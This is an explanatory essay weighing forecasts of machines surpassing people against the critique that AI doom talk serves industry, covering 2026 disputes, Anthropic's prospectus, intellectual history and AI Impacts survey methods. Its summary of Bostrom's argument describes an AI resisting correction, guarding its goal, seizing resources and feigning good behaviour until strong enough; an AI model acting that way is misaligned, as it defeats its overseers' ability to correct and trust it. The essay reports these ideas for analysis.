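# Will machines surpass people, or is that a story that serves the technology industry?

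## What does it mean to say that machines will become superior, and what is the objection?

In the superior-machines scenario, machines come to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, including programming, law, research, management and most other desk work. Some who expect this think it will happen soon, and some of those think it could end in human extinction. The objection, the commercial-interest critique, is that talk of superhuman or world-ending artificial intelligence (AI) spreads because it serves the companies that build AI. The scenario is about machines and the critique is about why people talk about them as they do, so both could be correct, although writers often treat them as rivals.

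The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Coxon anticipated that people would call his warning marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," in a post that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces at length. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, still said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were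 preparing to sell shares to the public. The newsletter Big Technology soon complained that only two opinions could get a hearing, that AI may well kill everyone and that saying so is advertising.

### Three claims in one story

What people call "the scenario" in these arguments is usually three claims together:

- (a) Machines will outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.
- (b) This will happen within years or a few decades.
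- (c) It may end in loss of human control or in human extinction.

A person can accept (a) and reject (b). Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry's claims, disagreed with Coxon "around timing" and thought that he exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes the passage in full. His objection applies only to (b). Marcus also used the word "plausible", but he was referring to Coxon's picture of how people inside the two companies think, not to any claim about extinction.

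Others accept (a) and (b) and reject (c). Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI from the optimists' side, told Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. He thinks that AI may already be smarter than any individual human. His probability of doom by 2050 is nevertheless "literally zero", because somebody has to pay for every data centre, and he expects a market with many players to stop any one system from running away with the future. (He also gives a 5% chance that every human body gets discarded for silicon by 2050. Plenty of people would call that doom, so some of the zero comes from what he chooses to count.)

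The claims also need not come true in order. CBS News quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that to be very dangerous an AI need not match all human abilities and "just needs to surpass enough of them". If he is right, (c) could come true before (a) does. Hubinger's fear, by contrast, depends on more than (a). He rates the risk from current models as low and worries about a far more capable system that emerges from recursive self-improvement.

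These claims need different evidence. Rising test scores are relevant to (a) and, with some extrapolation, to (b). They provide very little evidence for (c), which depends on what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

### Which claim the money rides on

A speaker's income can depend on one of the three claims and not on another, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. Anthropic is a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable AI models. On 26 October 2026 it made public its prospectus, the document that a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who buy shares on those terms are relying on (a) and (b). The market expected a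 valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and it is hard to see what would justify that if machines never take over much cognitive work, or do so in 150 years.

The same filing lists claim (c) under risk factors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". The law requires companies to disclose risks, so the presence of these warnings is weak evidence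 of what Anthropic believes or wants people to hear. How much the filing emphasizes them is better evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot" and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. So the filing presents (a) and (b) as reasons to invest and (c) as a risk to the business.

The critics reply, reasonably, that (c) helps to sell (a). Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, remarks that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". On this view, people who fear the product also come to believe that it is powerful. Whether investors and customers reason this way is an empirical question. But even on Serazio's account, companies are selling capability, so an AI executive has a clear motive to talk up (a) and (b) and a mixed motive about (c).

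### What the words mean

Several terms recur in forecasts and arguments about the scenario, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | In the same surveys, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated |
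| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches people across most cognitive work (definitions differ a good deal) |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field |
| Singularity | A supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or steer what happens |
| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power |

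Suppose that in 2032 a company releases a system that does any desk job as well as a competent professional, at twice the professional's wage. The system counts as AGI by the definition in the table, but not as HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, including roofing and nursing, more cheaply than people. If running costs fall far enough and robots can do the physical work by 2045, HLMI arrives then. Two forecasters who expect this same future could therefore give dates thirteen years apart, because one is dating AGI and the other HLMI.

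Definitions that look equivalent can also lead to very different forecasts. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys put decades between machines being able to do every task and the full automation of labour, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the second milestone should closely follow the first. A forecast date means little unless readers know which milestone the forecaster had in mind, and perhaps how the question was worded.

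"Superintelligence" is an even looser term. CBS News defines it as an AI agent "smarter than even the sharpest human minds" and says the idea is still theoretical. By that definition, Narayanan's remark that AI may already be smarter than any individual human would mean that superintelligence may already exist. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in autumn 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* takes him to mean a self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. That is a much stricter definition, and nobody in these exchanges claims that a machine has met it.

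People also often confuse AGI with the singularity. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), describes AGI as AI that exceeds human capacities in virtually any intellectual domain, which is closer to the table's definition of superintelligence. In the theory he attacks, crossing that threshold sets off an "intelligence explosion", a loop of self-improvement that leaves people behind. The explosion is an additional claim, because machines could match people at most cognitive work and then improve at an ordinary pace, limited by chips, electricity or the time that experiments take.

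People use "existential risk" in two ways. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that researchers who worry about uncontrollable AI use the term for human extinction. Researchers who study present harms such as biased hiring software use "existential" more broadly, for dangers to the existence of particular people or communities. Both groups may therefore agree that "AI poses an existential risk" while meaning quite different things.

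### The weak and the strong form of the critique

In its weak form, the commercial-interest critique holds that companies exploit the story. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction could make the technology look powerful, help companies recruit and attract investment, give executives a leading voice on regulation, and draw lawmakers' attention away from copyright and surveillance. These benefits don't depend on the danger being imaginary. The same paper reports that some critics want safety researchers to concede only that such talk benefits technology companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". Serazio similarly argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, even if the speaker doesn't intend the advertisement and the risk is real. The argument predates the 2026 quarrel. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes an earlier column in which the journalist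 Brian Merchant argued that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers.

The strong form of the objection holds that the story exists, or that people believe it, because of the money. Karl Bode comes close to saying this outright in *Selling You The End Of The World*, where he writes that doomsday scenarios "exist to misrepresent what modern software is capable of" and to frighten lawmakers into passing laws that free rich men from oversight. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* is more about why people believe the story than how it began. It argues that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, so journalists react with awe to an insider's 10% estimate and never ask where the number came from.

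Only the strong form of the objection bears on whether the scenario is likely. The weak form is like an insurer that sells flood cover and gains when people fear floods. It will advertise whether or not the river is dangerous, so a householder learns nothing about the river from the advertisements. In the strong form, the insurer also pays the people who read the river gauges, and their reports are the only reason anyone expects a flood. The forecast then loses its support, and the householder should go back to whatever she would have believed without it. The forecast could still be true, because a motive for making a claim does not refute it.

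So defenders of the strong form, unlike those of the weak form, have to show that the belief varies with financial interest. They could show, for example, that it was rare before anyone could profit from it, or that it is less common among people with nothing to gain. Quoting an executive who warned of catastrophe and then raised billions establishes only the weak form.

Seymour's essay in Jacobin uses the term "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that accepts and amplifies a technology's inflated claims. But Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He rejects (c) because he thinks a language model is a fixed function with no inner life and no persistence over time. On his view, it has "goals" only in the sense that observers describe its regular behaviour that way. He argues that the extinction story depends on treating this description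 as a cause, one that can generate new goals such as self-preservation. This is an argument about machines, and its merit does not depend on whether anyone has invested in OpenAI. The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without an inner life, just as a chess program can beat a person without wanting anything.

### Four positions

People can disagree about whether the scenario is likely and about whether talk of it is commercially useful, which gives four possible positions. The 2026 quarrel was mostly about claim (c), so it is simplest to sort people by that claim first. "Likely" here means likely enough to act on, even if the chance is below half. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction at "more than 10%".

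On one view, the industry's warnings about AI are a sales pitch that describes a real danger. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "a pitch deck too". It also says that "we are sprinting toward a cliff", because no company in the race can risk stopping.

Coxon's position is *likely and not useful*. He says that executives soften their language in the press and voice their fear in private, which would be odd if the warnings were advertising. Big Technology agrees that the warnings are not useful to the companies. It argues that they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations, so "if it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." But the newsletter also calls the risk of extinction unquantifiable, so it doesn't say whether (c) is likely.

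In its most familiar form, the critique is that machine superiority is unlikely but that predicting it is useful to the industry. Bode, Seymour and the technology critic Paris Marx take this view. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that predictions of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do.

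*Unlikely and not useful.* Techno-optimists who want AI built faster fit best here. They consider the fear groundless, and harmful because it encourages governments to restrict a valuable technology. Narayanan's figure of zero puts him on the "unlikely" side, but by itself it doesn't show who profits from the fear.

Some of the same people fall into different groups when sorted by (a). Narayanan joins Coxon under "likely", though they disagree about nearly everything that follows. Seymour stays in the same group because he thinks superintelligence is also a fantasy.

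## Where did the idea come from, and what part did funding play?

Most of the idea of superior machines was in print by 1965, before anyone could profit from it, which makes the strong form of the critique harder to defend. During the same decades, though, AI researchers made large promises to their funders and mostly failed to keep them. The idea and these promises had little to do with each other until about 2010, when people who already held the idea began to start companies because of it.

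### From Butler to Bostrom

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer, Samuel Butler, was a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He argued that machines were evolving much as animals had, with human choice in place of natural selection. People kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he predicted would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

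Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to repair them and above all to reproduce them. He added that people might one day hand over reproduction too, because doing so would be in their own interest. He gave no date, called the outcome "simply a question of time" and proposed destroying every machine immediately. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, as he also discussed the courtship of steam engines. He later developed the ideas in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, as the newspaper noted in a 1935 article, *Darwin Among the Machines* (Papers Past).

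The mathematician Alan Turing brought Butler's novel *Erewhon* into computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued against the view that a machine cannot think for you. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and at some stage to take control, as they do in *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing as also saying in 1951 that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

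Turing said little about why the machines would get so far ahead. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, supplied an argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
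2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

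The argument starts from a machine that is already far better than people, so Good also had to explain how to build one. Good (1962) had suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that one with the latent intelligence of a baby could probably be built for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People could then teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. In the 1965 paper, Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

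It is fairly safe to say that such a machine could improve on its own design, since people made that design and the machine is better at designing than people are. But an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming at a good size. Suppose that each generation of machines is 50% more capable than the last. After ten generations the machines are about 58 times as capable as the first. Now suppose that the gains halve each time, to 25%, 12.5% and so on. Capability then never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level, however many generations follow. Good's definition doesn't settle which pattern to expect. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection, pointing to physical limits on chips and to falling research productivity, according to a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*

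Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought that bans would fail because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that refused would only let another get there first. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) credits Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularising Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as something inevitable. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but he also said that he would be surprised if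 the event came after 2030, which is still in the future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier tried to estimate when superintelligence would arrive from trends in computer hardware, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about why the outcome might be fatal. He argued that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, because ability and goals vary independently. Whatever its goal, such a system would usually be more likely to achieve it if it stayed switched on, kept the goal unchanged and acquired more resources. A system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and perhaps to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. This is the most developed of the early arguments for claim (c), loss of control or extinction. It shows that the danger is possible, but how likely it is depends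 on how well developers can choose a system's goals and on whether the systems they build pursue long-term goals at all.

### Who paid these authors?

Butler jokingly presented his subject "gratis" to the members of the local Philosophical Society. Turing drew a salary from the University of Manchester, where Ferranti had just installed one of the first commercially sold computers. Although a few companies had computers to sell by then, nobody was selling thinking machines.

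Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he also thanked a typist at "IDA", probably the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American military research centre. Good had no ultraintelligent machine to sell, but he did consider what one would be worth. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and reasoned that the machine would be worth far more.

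Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote novels, so he had something to gain from a striking idea about the future. Bostrom's case is less clear. By the time his book appeared, an AI industry existed and Google had bought DeepMind. His institute at Oxford relied partly on donors who worried about human extinction, and in 2015 it received a grant from a programme that Elon Musk had funded. Still, he had been publishing on superintelligence since the 1990s.

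So the AI industry did not create the story. It may still have spread it, since very few people read Good in 1965 and a great many have now heard some version of his argument. The idea's age doesn't make it more likely to be right. Butler based claim (a), machine superiority itself, on watches and steam engines, which are weak evidence for it.

### What researchers promised their funders

The people trying to build thinking machines made more optimistic predictions, often to potential funders. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study at Dartmouth College. Their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and thought a carefully selected group could make a significant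 advance on at least one part of the problem in a single summer. The foundation paid for part of the study, which took place in 1956 and is usually considered the start of the field, but the problems listed in the proposal took decades.

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose research it funded. The system had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn some elementary distinctions, and most funders lost interest in neural networks for over a decade. Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks, as the perceptron was, but the Navy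 badly misjudged how long the technology would take to develop.

Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The prediction appeared in a book, not a grant application, but the US Defense Department was by then paying for much of the AI research at his university. He was predicting something close to what the AI Impacts surveys now call high-level machine intelligence, which machines had not reached by 1985.

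The British government's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research, and published his report in 1973. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One of his main reasons was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that must choose among ten options at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a method that solves a small test problem may be useless on a real one. Britain then withdrew most public support for AI research outside a few universities. American military funders also cut back in the 1970s and asked for work with clearer practical uses. Researchers call such periods of reduced funding "AI winters".

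Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, promising computers that would reason, understand ordinary language and translate it within about ten years. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI company, and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to respond. The United States and Britain both reacted to the Japanese project by funding large programmes of their own. The project produced working parallel computers but missed its main goals, and cheaper general-purpose machines made its hardware largely irrelevant. The American market for specialised AI computers also collapsed in the late 1980s, and a second AI winter followed.

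This record is the critics' best historical evidence, and it bears mainly on claim (b), that machine superiority will come soon. Researchers who needed funds repeatedly said that large advances were close, and they were wrong about the timing. Nobody in these episodes raised money by warning that AI might kill everyone, though Feigenbaum and McCorduck did appeal to the fear of losing to Japan.

Researchers still had an incentive to exaggerate after the AI winters. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a "novelty trap", in which investors offer plenty of money but expect quick results, so researchers overstate the speed and originality of their work and play down doubts about safety. Her examples include Musk, who in 2015 called self-driving almost a solved problem. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, many years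 later than he implied. As with the perceptron, the promise was premature but not entirely wrong about the technology.

### Believers start companies

DeepMind, the oldest of today's best-known frontier companies, brought the two histories together. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on how to define and measure superintelligent machines, and had discussed their dangers. In 2010 he started the company in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel, an important early backer, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel helped fund. The institute that ran it had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning about superintelligence for years. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, who had become worried about AI after reading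 Yudkowsky.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Musk and others founded it as a non-profit laboratory. They announced that they wanted to benefit humanity without needing to generate a financial return. Earlier that year Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he had told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

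Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn led the first large investment. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led a much larger one in 2022. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

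Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say that they opposed much of this. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Dario Amodei against scaling up AI systems before he joined OpenAI. They have an interest in this account because they are selling a book against the companies, and there may have been no other witnesses. The page also quotes Altman's own words from 2015, which are better evidence because he published them before OpenAI existed.

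The founders were talking about the danger before they had a product to sell, so it is hard to argue that the belief was a marketing device from the start. That doesn't show they were disinterested. Altman was already a professional investor when he wrote his warning, and within the year he had helped found an organisation to deal with the threat.

Money also affected which believers became influential. Yudkowsky and Altman both thought superhuman AI might end humanity, but Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should race to build it, while Altman concluded that the right people should build it first. Only Altman's conclusion gave venture capitalists something to invest in. So even if every founder was sincere, investment would have favoured people who feared superhuman AI but planned to build it, and those people now have by far the largest budgets for telling the public about AI.

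### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists who study expectations in science and technology have described how this kind of commitment grows. Harro van Lente set out the process in *Promising Technology* (1993), and Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, surveyed the field in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). A researcher says that a technology will be able to do something remarkable. The claim attracts a grant, which pays for staff and equipment. Other laboratories and firms join in because they don't want to be left behind. By then many people's jobs and reputations depend on the claim, the funders want to know when they will get what they paid for, and researchers have to do what they had only said they could do.

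Governments can get caught in the same way. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, Bareis and Katzenbach found a "lock-in" effect in AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, as governments that had invested in AI and made promises about it then had to show returns and keep those promises. OpenAI is an even clearer case. It began with a promise to work free of financial pressure, then created a profit-making arm to pay for computing power. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed to treat AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

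In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies the sociology of expectations to AGI. He argues that ordinary hype gathers around a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now, and attention and investment can continue for much longer. A company that promises insulin has failed if it doesn't make any, but general intelligence is vague enough that a company promising it can present a chatbot or a scientific discovery as progress and carry on.

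Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine areas of uncertainty that keep the hype about AGI going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. He treats predictions of disaster as part of the same hype, since they make AGI seem inevitable and let company leaders pose as guardians of the future.

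He explains well why interest in AGI survives so many missed dates, but he is less convincing on whether AGI is possible. He first calls its feasibility controversial and later says that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", without having shown that. He also traces AGI to financial interests and political agendas more than to scientific progress. That may fit the term, which two researchers popularised in the 2000s, but Turing and Good had the underlying idea without any venture capitalists involved. The promises are also easier to check than he suggests. He reports that Legg in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and that Hassabis in 2025 spoke of 2030. Simon's prediction had a date too, and it failed. He could argue more persuasively that forecasters lose very little when such a date passes.

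How an expectation spreads is also weak evidence of whether it will come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers and their suppliers began to plan around his forecast, each afraid of falling behind the others, and it held for decades, partly because they had all committed to it. The Fifth Generation project attracted money and allies in much the same way, but it missed its goals.

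Bareis and colleagues come closer to asking whether the claims are true, because they examine what arguments about AI catastrophe assume. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 233 items and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. Many of the papers calculated probabilities or dates, and many described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics that this growth depends on, and only one explicitly addressed the strategic interests and power of the large technology companies.

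The review has limits, some of which it acknowledges. It excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, and critics of the scenario seem to publish in journals that the two databases don't cover. It mostly reports that "many" or "few" papers make an assumption, without giving counts. It also says that futures of this kind can be neither proven nor disproven, yet concludes that these are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible trajectories deserving priority from policymakers. A gap in the literature can't support that conclusion, because papers can leave out a subject and still be right about how plausible the scenario is.

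Leaving physical conditions out of a forecast is more serious than leaving out ownership. A forecast that machines will soon do all cognitive work is weaker if it ignores how much electricity and how many chips that would take. But anyone who follows the reviewers' advice also has to count investment, which pays for the chips and data centres. Companies that raise money by telling investors that machines will surpass people make (a) somewhat more likely, at least until the investors lose patience, as the funders of the 1970s and 1980s did.

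## When do AI researchers expect machines to outperform people?

Most AI researchers do not run a company or raise money for one, so their forecasts are a useful check on what founders say. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest-running series of these forecasts, having surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024, the researchers' combined answers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For respondents who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined answer was 2098.

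### How the AI Impacts survey works

AI Impacts tries to contact everyone who has recently published at selected leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 they have also included the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. This method counts a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same as a famous professor, and leaves out engineers at frontier companies who publish nothing.

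The survey invitation is deliberately vague. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 version gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, and AI Impacts sent an advance notice and many reminders. These measures are meant to get answers from people with no particular interest in the subject, since the results would otherwise mostly reflect the views of enthusiasts.

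No respondent sees every question. Software randomly assigns people to different versions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of them. In the 2023 survey, about a quarter of respondents answered a certain question about extinction. The others had received one of two similar questions, but some readers of the results concluded that they had skipped it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

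AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. In the *fixed-probabilities* framing, respondents name the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the *fixed-years* framing, they give the probability that it will have happened by each of three dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead. People tend to put a milestone later in the fixed-years framing, so AI Impacts uses both and pools the results.

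Either way, each person supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. The analysts then do the following:

1. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve comes from a family called gamma distributions. It starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers control how soon and how steeply it climbs.
2. For each future year *t*, they average the heights of all *n* curves: F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] / *n*.
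3. They report the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the 50% point 10, 30 and 200 years away, and the analysts fit the simplest gamma curve to each answer. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 31 years. If the most sceptical researcher had said 2,000 years instead of 200, the result would move only to about 36 years, whereas a plain average of the three dates would jump from 80 years to 680. Averaging the curves therefore keeps a few extreme answers from dominating. Very different opinions can produce the same average, however, so 2042 should not be read as a date on which researchers agree. And since every curve eventually approaches 100%, a person who thinks the milestone will never arrive can only be counted as expecting it very late.

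Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, which can affect the result considerably. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists a median answer of 100 years until there is a 50% chance of full automation of labour, while the combined forecast from the same survey was about 120 years.

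### What the four surveys found

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives detailed figures for the latest survey. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents answered it.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (every task) | 50% year for full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap |
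|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060, depending on the analysis | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right if the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

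The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Over the next year it moved twelve or thirteen years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that year, and many researchers saw for the first time what large language models could do. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six venues instead of two, so some of the shift could come from sampling a somewhat different population. In the 2024 answers, the date was another five years earlier.

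A common complaint about AI forecasts is that they always put AGI about twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls this "moving horizon" bias. It cites work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found in a small dataset that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. If the AI Impacts respondents were doing this, their predicted date would get about a year later every year. Instead, it moved 19 years earlier over eight years, which cut the expected wait from 45 years to 18. But 18 years is within the 15-to-25-year range, so the next few surveys will be a better test of this bias than the first four.

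The 50% year also doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

### Why similar questions give dates 56 years apart

Under AI Impacts' definitions, machines that can do every task should also be able to fill every occupation. If anything, full automation of occupations should come slightly earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

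Respondents give the opposite order, by decades. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should be alike and the gap must come mainly from the questions. The gap also doesn't come from the time employers would take to replace their staff, at least officially. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz quotes the instructions for the HLMI question, which are to ignore jobs where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

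The gap has a few plausible explanations. Before respondents reach the question about full automation, they give dates for particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one they expect to be among the last automated, which makes them think about hard cases. "Every task" is more abstract, and a machine-learning researcher may take "task" to mean the sort of thing that appears in a benchmark. People thinking about occupations may also imagine hospitals and labour unions, and so predict adoption despite the instructions. None of this is established. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute.

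The review of forecasting methods understates the puzzle because it compares full automation with the wrong definition of HLMI. It describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Full automation requires far more than that, so a later date for it would be no surprise. But under the definition that AI Impacts uses, HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event, and respondents contradict one another about when it will happen.

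The gap between the answers to the two questions suggests that most researchers have no settled view of when machines will surpass people, since those who did would give similar dates to both. It suggests instead that they work out an answer on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. I would expect this from people whose job is to improve image classifiers rather than to forecast the economy, but it means that neither 2042 nor 2098 should be presented as "what experts think".

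Even so, the choice of headline matters, because someone can quote the earlier date to alarm people or the later one to calm them, both from the same survey. AI Impacts has tended to lead with the earlier date. Grace (2022) acknowledged this in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where she called her headline forecast "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

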